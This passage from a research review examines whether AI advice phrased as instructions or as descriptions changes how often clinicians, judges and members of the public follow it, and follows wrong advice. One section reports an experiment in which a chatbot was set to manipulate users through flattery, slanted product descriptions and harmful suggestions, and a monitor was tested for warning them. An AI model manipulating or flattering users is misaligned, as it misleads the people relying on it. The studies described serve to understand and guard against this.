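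The clinicians' results are more encouraging, because they responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the flags left them room to judge the model's advice. But the two estimates are uncertain, and the real difference could be small. The experiment also didn't establish which men were really dangerous, so it can't show whether the flags led to better decisions overall.

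A flag and a recommendation also carry different information. "Risk of violence" doesn't indicate how high the risk is, or whether the model rated it high enough to justify calling the police. "You should call for police help" implies that it did. And because calls needing medical help got no flag, people in the flag group saw either a warning or nothing, while the others saw one of two opposite instructions. That difference alone could make recommendations look more powerful. A closer comparison would have shown the flag group a message such as "our model found a low risk of violence" on the calls without a flag.

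### Emergency and intensive care

Two later experiments with doctors don't show the same advantage for less directive advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about badly injured children in the emergency department. Thirty-five providers, most of them doctors, from six health systems listened to 12 simulated cases, each about 90 seconds long. They had until 30 seconds after each recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

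In three of the cases, the clinicians had no AI. In another three, a display collected the child's injuries and vital signs as they came up in the recording and highlighted anything abnormal. In the other six, the display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, a significant improvement. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds were 1.44 times as high with recommendations as with information alone, but the plausible range was 0.96 to 2.14, so the experiment did not establish that either display was better. It also found no significant difference in accuracy between cases with correct recommendations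 and cases with wrong ones.

Many of the doctors barely used the recommendations, so that result is only weak evidence that wrong ones were harmless. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the doctor had answered and moved on before it appeared. The AI gave 102 wrong recommendations. After seeing one, doctors switched to a wrong answer twice and gave a wrong first answer six times. Most of the others who saw a wrong recommendation had already chosen an answer and kept it. Eight cases are too few to show how persuasive a wrong recommendation is when it arrives in time.

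The benefit of recommendations is also uncertain. When doctors settled on an answer while still listening, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were the same up to that point. The few answers they changed later can explain only part of this gap, so some of the apparent benefit probably came from chance or differences between the cases.

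The doctors' comments give some support to the idea that disagreeing with a recommendation feels risky. Several worried that ignoring the AI could lead to legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them, and a surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. They had fewer worries about the display that only gathered information. But some readers will look for an instruction even in a description, and they have to guess when the description is vague. In an earlier round of interviews, another doctor complained that a label such as "medium risk" left him wondering "is it recommended, or is it not?"

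#### Adjusting poor advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and too much or too little of either can harm the patient. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations had looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in several groups of complex cases, so the researchers chose six complex cases for the experiment.

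Each physician treated four to six of these patients and received AI advice on all but one. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Five experienced specialists had already rated every possible treatment. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. They also estimated how often physicians would have chosen optimally if they had always followed the advice.

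| Advice | Optimal choices | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

The most direct advice led to the best decisions, even though the recommendations were poor. But the only statistically significant difference between formats was between recommending a treatment and giving options to avoid. None of the three formats differed significantly from working without AI.

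The result goes against the idea that less directive advice protects people from a system's mistakes, but the study didn't compare instructions with descriptions. All three formats guide action. "Options to avoid" is a set of prohibitions, and "options to consider" is a shortlist. No group saw only the predicted risks of every treatment, or only a summary of the patient's condition. The single recommendation was also worded mildly, as "a treatment plan you may want to consider", and a blunter order might have had a different effect.

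To see how physicians overcame the poor recommendations, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and checked whether each decision matched the recommendation, was next to it, or was further away. Physicians without AI chose the treatment the AI would have recommended 8.0% of the time, while those who saw the recommendation chose it 26.8% of the time. This increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so some physicians did follow bad recommendations.

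Others used the recommendation as a starting point. A physician might, for example, accept the AI's plan for fluids but change the vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. The share who chose a neighbouring treatment rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, although that increase could be due to chance, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a patient, and one compared it to having someone "watching over me judging my decision".

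There are two reasons for caution about this explanation. The researchers added the analysis after they had collected the data, and adapting bad advice can lead to a good decision only when a good treatment is close to the recommended one. This was often true in these cases. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment were far more likely to make an optimal choice than those who chose something further away.

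The other two formats did less to help physicians tell good advice from bad. Those who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Several were frustrated that very different treatments were presented with similar confidence. The advice on options to avoid was sometimes poor because it included a good treatment, and in those cases the share of physicians who chose a listed option fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A wrong instruction not to act can therefore change decisions too, and the error is easy to miss because the treatment is never given.

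### How often doctors stop a dangerous recommendation

A study of antidepressant choices gave less reassuring results. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. On a scale where 1 means that every choice was the best one, clinicians scored 0.357 without AI and measurably lower, 0.299, after a wrong recommendation. Correct recommendations raised the score only to 0.384, not a significant improvement. No group saw information without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether a description of the same drugs would have done less harm.

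In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch dangerous advice in a realistic simulated ward. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were unsafe.

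Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a second opinion, which would probably have exposed the mistake. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations. In the formula for expected harm, 83% or 92% would be an estimate of *c*. Both are much higher than the 20% used for instructions in the invented example.

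Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, and Festor and colleagues note that this may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers told them that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients. The doctors had also chosen their own doses first, so an extreme recommendation stood out. Even so, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless someone else stepped in.

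The physicians also seem to have caught the errors without checking the patient again. The 19 whose eye movements the researchers could track looked more at the AI's screen when a recommendation was unsafe, but not significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart. They probably compared the recommendation with the dose they already had in mind. A patient who asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take usually has no dose in mind.

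### What could reconcile the results

None of these experiments fully meets the first test. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation implied a judgment about risk that the flag left out. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation came with a risk prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues compared three kinds of guidance with one another. The icing experiment comes closest, and in it wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports. The other results may differ because different people were deciding under different conditions.

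Professional training does not seem to be enough protection. Adam and colleagues' clinicians followed the biased recommendations about as much as non-experts did, within the uncertainty of the estimates, and experience made no difference among the naval officers. Familiarity with the particular problem may matter more. The pilots lost most from wrong information when they faced kinds of icing they didn't know well. Clinicians rarely have to choose between the police and an ambulance, whereas most of the sepsis physicians rated themselves as experts in the treatment they were choosing. A lawyer may be well placed to catch a chatbot's bad instruction about her own field, but she may be no better than anyone else at catching one about her kidneys.

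People under time pressure appear to stick with whichever came first, the AI's answer or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start and moved away from wrong predictions more when they had more time. They also describe one by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own decision before seeing a recommendation. With more time, they were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. This pattern fits the flight planners, who were strongly influenced by an early suggestion, and the trauma doctors, many of whom had answered before the recommendation appeared. People who ask a chatbot what to do usually see its answer before forming their own, and they have little time to reconsider if the question is urgent.

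Participants also differed in how easily they could check the advice. The intensive care physicians could compare an extreme dose with their own, but the hotline participants had only a short summary of a call and couldn't ask the caller anything. They couldn't find out whether the model was right, so the phrasing of its advice may have influenced them more. This could also explain why the non-experts ignored the flags, since a flag gave them little they could use, while a recommendation at least gave them an answer.

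Perhaps the most important difference is whether people can adjust the advice or only accept or reject it. The sepsis physicians could keep half of a recommendation and change the rest, so a poor plan could still lead them to a good one. The hotline participants had only two choices, so anyone who followed a wrong recommendation made the same mistake as the model. Jacobs and colleagues' clinicians were in between. The AI highlighted one antidepressant and listed four others below it, which were still reasonable when the highlighted one was a poor choice. A clinician could switch to a better drug on the list, but she had to reject the main recommendation to do so, because she couldn't accept only part of it.

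If this explanation is right, the danger of an instruction depends partly on how much a cautious reader can limit the harm. A patient who reads "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" can take 200 mg instead, but if she has advanced kidney disease, ibuprofen is the wrong drug at either dose. A programmer who reads "Run `git reset --hard`" can only run the command or not run it, unless he knows to save his work first.

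## Experiments with members of the public

Most people who ask a chatbot what to do are not pilots or doctors, and they usually live with the result themselves. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested how often such people act on the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 UK adults each spent about 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned to say whether they had followed its advice.

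Participants chose to talk about their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied three parts of the system prompt, the hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave. They requested either specific, concrete advice or general advice, put either a lot of emphasis or little emphasis on safety, and either included or left out the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. They randomly assigned people to the eight possible combinations, so they could estimate the effect of each part by comparing the four groups that had one version with the four that had the other. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about hobbies.

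In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The control figure is high because the chatbot gave that group advice too, about hobbies, so the comparison doesn't show what people do when they get only information. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a later version of the trial with 6,474 participants, in which up to 79% followed the advice.

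| Part of the prompt | Change in the share of messages containing advice | Effect on follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete advice | +0.02 | No reliable effect |
| Emphasis on safety | −0.04 | No reliable effect |
| Personal information | No reliable change | Up from 73.6% to 77.7% |

### Why asking for actionable advice may have made no difference

The prompt in the first row may hardly have changed what participants read. It raised the share of messages containing advice by 0.02, while the difference between the advice groups and the hobby group was 0.52. The first row therefore doesn't establish that people respond in the same way however directly a chatbot tells them what to do.

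If the prompt does little to change the advice, the trial could miss even a strong effect of wording. Suppose specific advice raises follow-through by 20 percentage points, but the prompt makes the advice specific in only one extra conversation out of ten. Follow-through would then rise by only two points. The plausible range for the effect of personal information was 0.2 to 8 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss a two-point effect.

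Counting messages is also a poor check on wording. The counting program treated both "You might want to try meditation" and "I recommend that you start with small steps" as advice, so the count could have stayed the same even if the prompt had turned vague suggestions into exact ones. Luettgau and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of how concrete the advice was didn't predict whether people followed it. That is a little more evidence against a large effect, although people who found the advice concrete may have differed from the others in many ways.

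Even if the prompt had worked perfectly, the trial would have compared two kinds of directive, because no group received only a description of the options. "Walk for 20 minutes after lunch" is more specific than "Get more exercise," but both tell the reader to act.

Participants also reported their own follow-through. Some may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. If people exaggerated equally in every group, the comparisons between prompts would still be roughly right, but the 75.6% figure would be too high. The analysis recorded only whether each person followed the advice, so resigning from a job counted the same as going to bed earlier.

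The trial provides even less evidence about wrong advice, because the researchers tried to remove it. A second model checked each message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to rewrite any that were flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The trial therefore estimates *a*, follow-through, for advice that was mostly acceptable, but not *c*, the chance that someone catches an error in time.

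### Advice with high stakes

Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the stakes of a chatbot's advice and whether people followed it. They had a language model rate the most important advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did.

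These comparisons are observational, because nobody assigned participants to serious or trivial problems. People who bring a serious decision to a chatbot may already trust it more than others do. Most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, and the trial didn't record whether people checked the riskier advice before acting on it. But if people follow advice about as often when the stakes are higher, the expected harm from errors rises in proportion to the stakes, unless people also catch more of the errors.

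Following the advice had no clear benefit. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, and after two to three weeks the groups did not differ. Well-being scores could miss some benefits, though, such as a higher salary. If the benefits are small, instructions are harder to justify. In the invented example of expected harm, acting on correct advice gained 4 units, and instructions were better than descriptions at error rates below about 4%. If the gain were only 1 unit, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

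### Choosing a pension portfolio

An experiment with pension savers recorded what people chose instead of relying on self-reports. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions require them to choose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products, using a table of the products' past returns and risks. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could revise their original choice. A bonus that depended on their portfolio's performance gave them a reason to choose carefully.

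The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio, with more money in risky products, and GPT-4o had produced a more conservative one from the same table. Half of each group also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI, but not which model.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. For example, if one group had been advised to put 60% of their money into risky products and the other 10%, the risky share of their final portfolios would have differed by about 18 percentage points on average, instead of 50. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people revised their choice. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested change.

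The AI had used the same table as the participants, so its recommendation contained no new data about the products, and people were responding to its judgment about those data. Someone who finds a table of 11 investments confusing may sensibly trust a program to analyse it. But participants saw either the aggressive or the conservative portfolio at random, so chance affected how much risk they took.

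The recommendations made no detectable difference to the portfolios' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Adding an explanation didn't detectably change people's choices or their willingness to follow a recommendation either, although with 100 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Like the sepsis physicians, these savers had made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and they could accept part of the advice. Both conditions probably limited the advice's influence. No group received a description of the risks without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether that would have had less influence.

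### Recommendations, information and reasons

People often say they prefer advice that gives them information. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes two studies by the psychologists Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio. In the first, hundreds of students imagined making decisions such as which job to apply for. They rated how satisfied they would be if a friend recommended an option, recommended against one, suggested a way to decide, gave information about the options, or sympathised. They liked all five, but consistently preferred information.

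In the second study, a new group of students imagined they had asked an expert. They still rated information highest, but they also welcomed a specific recommendation, especially about investing an inheritance. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dose or a legal deadline is probably closer to this second case. Neither study measured what people would do, and someone can prefer a full explanation but still act more readily on a single instruction.

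Reasons can also help people reject bad advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that advice from language models about everyday moral dilemmas persuaded participants as much as advice from humans, even though participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. But people rarely adopted moral advice with poor justifications, according to the summary of this research in *Tailored to you* (2026).

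This result is compatible with the pension experiment. A plausible explanation may add little to a recommendation's influence, while a bad one gives the reader a reason to reject it. The kidney patient may have no way to judge "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen." If the chatbot adds "because it is gentle on the kidneys," she may remember her doctor saying the opposite.

It is less clear whether chatbots should encourage people to reflect. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants faced four scenarios that tend to produce biased decisions, such as continuing with a project because of the money already spent on it. One group had no AI, one could click to see AI advice, one saw the advice automatically, and one saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce the biases, but its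 effect depended on the design and the bias.

AI advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when the advice was wrong. Offering money for accuracy made people more willing to say they didn't know, both with and without AI, so the effect of the advice remained about the same. In one experiment, 853 people had no control over whether they received advice, so the effect can't be explained only by people who were already keen to answer asking the AI for help.

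### Forceful and direct language

Experiments on health messages provide some support for Brehm's theory that people resist pressure. A research review covered by PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* found that most of these experiments made messages sound threatening by using directive wording such as "must" or "have to". Some added exclamation marks, absolute claims or explicit statements that the reader had no choice. People who felt more reactance were less likely to agree with a message or to intend to change their behaviour, but the relationship was weak.

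These features make the experiments hard to apply to the difference between instructions and descriptions. A message that says "You must stop, there is no excuse!" is more forceful than "You could think about stopping," but it also sounds more certain and less polite, and both messages are directives. An intention to change doesn't always lead to a change, so even a message that clearly affects intentions might have little effect on what people do.

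Reactance theory also seems to apply to personal advice. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested it in a web experiment with 955 people. The data fitted the theory's sequence, in which people perceive a threat and then react, better than the alternatives.

There is less evidence on chatbots. In a doctoral thesis, Hashemi (2025) examined whether people's willingness to follow a chatbot's advice depended on how directly it was worded and how well it matched their earlier preferences. Directness had no independent effect, but people showed less reactance to advice that matched their preferences and were more willing to follow it. If this holds more widely, a wrong instruction may be most dangerous when it tells people to do what they already wanted to do.

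No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only whether the same AI answer was an instruction or a description. Hashemi varied how direct the language was, the UK trial varied how specific the advice should be, and Adam and colleagues' flags and recommendations differed in content as well as form. The first of the three tests therefore remains open for chatbots.

The missing experiment would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true follow-through rates were 75% for instructions and 70% for descriptions. It would also need to include some wrong answers, with safeguards, to test whether people catch fewer errors in instructions.

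### Confidence and tone

An AI's expressed confidence can easily be mistaken for an instruction. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) studied confidence without any instructions from the AI. They asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants also saw an AI's prediction, which was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

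All three kinds of information helped people make more accurate judgments. Showing the AI's confidence, or its accuracy for similar people, also helped participants tell when to trust it. The predictions were descriptive statements, so people can adjust how much they rely on an AI based on how confident it seems, even when it doesn't tell them what to do.

Behzad and colleagues deliberately included overconfident mistakes. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 individuals in the main task, and for half of these the displayed confidence was misleadingly high, which gave people a reason to accept the wrong answer. The displayed confidence could warn people about the other four mistakes. Better trust on average doesn't mean that people resisted confident errors. Showing confidence would prevent the most harm if a system were least confident where it is most often wrong.

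*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives weaker evidence that confident wording persuades people. Claude and DeepSeek used many emphatic words when trying to persuade people, which seemed to partly explain why people complied. But the researchers did not randomly vary those words, which may have accompanied other persuasive features. DeepSeek was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, even though its style appeared to help.

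A warm tone may matter less when the stakes are high. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) compared supportive and precise advice about cybersecurity and public health in high-risk and low-risk situations. Supportive language increased people's emotional trust in the AI. This trust predicted whether they would follow the advice when the risk was low, but not when it was high. Trust in the AI's competence and reliability was the strongest predictor in both fields. This suggests that people use a different standard for risky advice, even though the UK trial found little change in how often they follow it.

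### Warnings during a conversation

A warning might help people catch bad advice even if the chatbot doesn't improve. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people in the United States, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. At ten points, the researchers had the chatbot try to manipulate the user by flattering them, favouring one product, claiming to have human memories, introducing an unrelated topic, or giving harmful advice, such as to include clients' names in the presentation. The user then made a choice, and the researchers recorded how often people chose what the chatbot favoured.

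A separate program monitored the conversation. In two groups, a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation, and a short question invited the user to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the question, but the other had to write a reply. Two more groups learned about the manipulative tactics beforehand, and the control group received no help. Each group had 30 people.

| Help | Choices that followed the chatbot |
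|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that users could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. One choice was between two hotels, and the chatbot favoured the one with worse reviews and a higher price. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warnings. The chatbot was supposed to describe the favoured hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence, so a slanted description may have been enough to influence people without an order to book.

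The experiment doesn't show how much of this behaviour the manipulation caused, because every group faced it. Some people in the control group might have chosen the expensive hotel anyway. The warning program also raised false alarms, an average of about four per person over 18 ordinary messages in the group that could dismiss the warnings. The compliance figures cover only the manipulative messages, so they don't show whether people also became more suspicious of good suggestions.

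Asking people to notice manipulation would have been a poor way to measure the benefit. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people followed suggestions accompanied by flattery 77% of the time and flagged them only 4% of the time. People in the UK trial were also more likely to follow advice after conversations with more flattery, although neither study was designed to test the effect of flattery.

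### When the reader is another program

Software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks, also read instructions. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to add a comment to each function (a named block of code) they wrote or changed. Claude Opus 5 followed the rule in 78.0% of sessions when it began "Add the comment" but in 64.2% when it began "If you add or modify a Python function". For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 71.6% and 35.6%. The condition was true in every session the researchers counted. They tested only one sentence in each style, so the exact words may have mattered. If the pattern holds for other rules, adding a condition such as "unless the user has kidney disease" could make an instruction safer for a human reader but make a software agent less likely to follow it.

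Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier for a company. When the prompt said that a regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose one every time. When the prompt said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, Gemini chose a certified supplier 40% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Flash still chose one every time. But the second prompt, as the paper quotes it, leaves out the requirement to use certified suppliers, so Gemini's drop could come from the missing information as well as the missing command.

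## Records of decisions and conversations outside the laboratory

A 2011 change in Kentucky law added a recommendation to the estimate of each defendant's risk that judges could already hear when deciding on bail. The recommendation followed directly from the estimate, so the change came close to the experiment that nobody has yet run on chatbots. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used records of about 131,000 cases to measure how much the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions.

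### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Within a day of an arrest, a court officer interviewed the defendant, worked through a checklist and phoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints the checklist. A defendant got, for example, seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for having no settled local address. The judge heard only whether the total meant the risk of the defendant missing a court date or being arrested again before trial was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

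Judges often set money bail, a sum that defendants must post to get out of jail. Albright calls release without money bail "lenient bail." From June 8, 2011, the state recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

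Any judge who knew the risk level could work out the recommendation, so if recommendations influenced judges only as evidence, their decisions should not have changed. The state had set its cut-off far from judges' usual practice, which left plenty of room for change. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but before the law judges had granted lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched judges' existing practice.

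One of Albright's two methods is a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in lenient bail among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants over the same period. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general push to empty the jails. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more among the low- and moderate-risk defendants, the group with recommendations. Their starting rate was 31%, so this was an increase of about half.

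The other method, *difference-in-discontinuities*, uses only defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but after the law the judge received a recommendation only for the first. The judge also heard "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap at the cut-off before the law from the gap after it.

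| Dividing line | Does the recommendation change at this line after the law? | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | Yes | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate risk | No | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with 14 points, so an extra 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40%.

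#### Judges who had ignored the scores

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been hearing the risk level for the first time, and that new information could have changed their decisions.

To estimate how often judges used the risk label before the law, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, when every judge was supposed to hear it. If judges responded to the label the same way whenever they heard it, they used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

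Up to a fifth of the label's effect could therefore be included in the 6.2 points at the line between moderate and high risk. The label's effect there can't have been more than 8.1 points, because 80% of it could be no larger than the earlier gap of 6.5 points. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

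That range allows for judges who had ignored the scores, but not for chance variation. Albright had less than three months of cases from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. The calculation also assumes that judges had used the risk level equally often at both lines.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a minor charge and had no risk points, so any judge could see that they were low risk without hearing the label. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright also left out minor offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of those cases changed in 2011.

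The Kentucky decisions are better evidence on the first test of a distinct axis than any of the experiments with clinicians, because they were real and the risk estimate stayed the same. But the recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge who rejected it had to explain why. Either of those could have influenced judges who would have ignored the same words on a screen.

### Who takes the blame

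Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she sets bail that he can't pay, nobody learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh. Once the state recommends release, a judge can point to the legislature when a release goes badly, so she risks less by being lenient. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has a similar mechanism, in which decision-makers lose more from a mistake if they went against a recommendation.

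Lenient bail increased at every score from 0 to 13, which fits the account that the recommendation protected judges in all those cases. Albright also cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But court records don't include motives. Judges would have behaved the same way if they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or if they found it quicker to agree than to give a reason.

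How far the result applies to chatbots depends on the explanation. If the effect depends on shared blame, it would largely disappear for someone deciding about her own kidneys, who has no legislature to blame and no voters to face. It could remain for a doctor or an accountant who uses a chatbot at work and may have to defend her decision later.

Albright measures what judges decided, not what defendants did next, and doesn't sort the recommendations into right and wrong ones. A recommendation to release is right for a defendant who would return for trial without incident, and wrong for one who would assault somebody the following week. In the formula for expected harm, the study is evidence about *a*, follow-through, but leaves *c* unknown. The judges may have accepted mostly the sound recommendations, or good and bad ones alike. A bad recommendation would also mainly harm the defendant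 or the public, not the judge who read it.

### Miscalculated sentences

Maryland's courts used worksheets to calculate recommended sentences, which judges were free to ignore. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used arithmetical mistakes in the worksheets to compare similar cases with different recommendations. About 10% of the recommendations in the working paper's data contained such mistakes. According to Albright's summary, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences that judges imposed.

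The mistakes' influence depended on the crime. In the 2011 version of the paper, Bushway and colleagues found no effect for property crimes, perhaps because judges see so many that they don't need the worksheet. Judges followed the recommendation more closely, right or wrong, for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. Unfamiliar problems also made the pilots in the icing experiment more vulnerable to wrong information. Tentative evidence suggested that parole boards later offset some of the mistakes' remaining influence.

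These judges had the whole case in front of them, yet some passed a different sentence because someone had made an arithmetic error on the worksheet. That is good evidence that people with long professional training follow mistaken recommendations in real decisions. It is weaker evidence that they were misled because the error told them what to do. A miscalculated worksheet also misstates what the guidelines prescribe, and no group of judges received the false statement without the recommendation. "Wrong" here means only that the number departed from the state's formula, so a sentence that was too short by that formula may still have been just.

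### Removing the option to release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk-assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then changed it so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that actual releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention more often, and officers followed those recommendations at almost the same rate as before.

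A system that can't recommend release makes an error of omission whenever release would have been the better choice. Hausman's figures suggest that such omissions can change decisions as much as bad recommendations can. But they don't show how many of the extra detentions were mistakes, and they don't isolate the recommendation's effect. Albright points out that the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so officers had different information too. They were also less independent than judges, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release against the tool's advice.

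### Beliefs and actions in 1.5 million conversations

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a record of conversations rather than decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read and rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, although that is a loose standard for a scale with only four levels.

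The study is unusual because it rated distorted beliefs and distorted actions separately. *Reality distortion* is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs. *Value judgment distortion* is the risk that people let the AI decide what is right or what matters. *Action distortion* is the risk from handing over decisions or actions that ought to reflect a person's own values, such as what to write to an estranged sister. Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for each because they could rarely tell from a conversation what happened afterwards.

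The rates below come from the summary that Anthropic published with the paper.

| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
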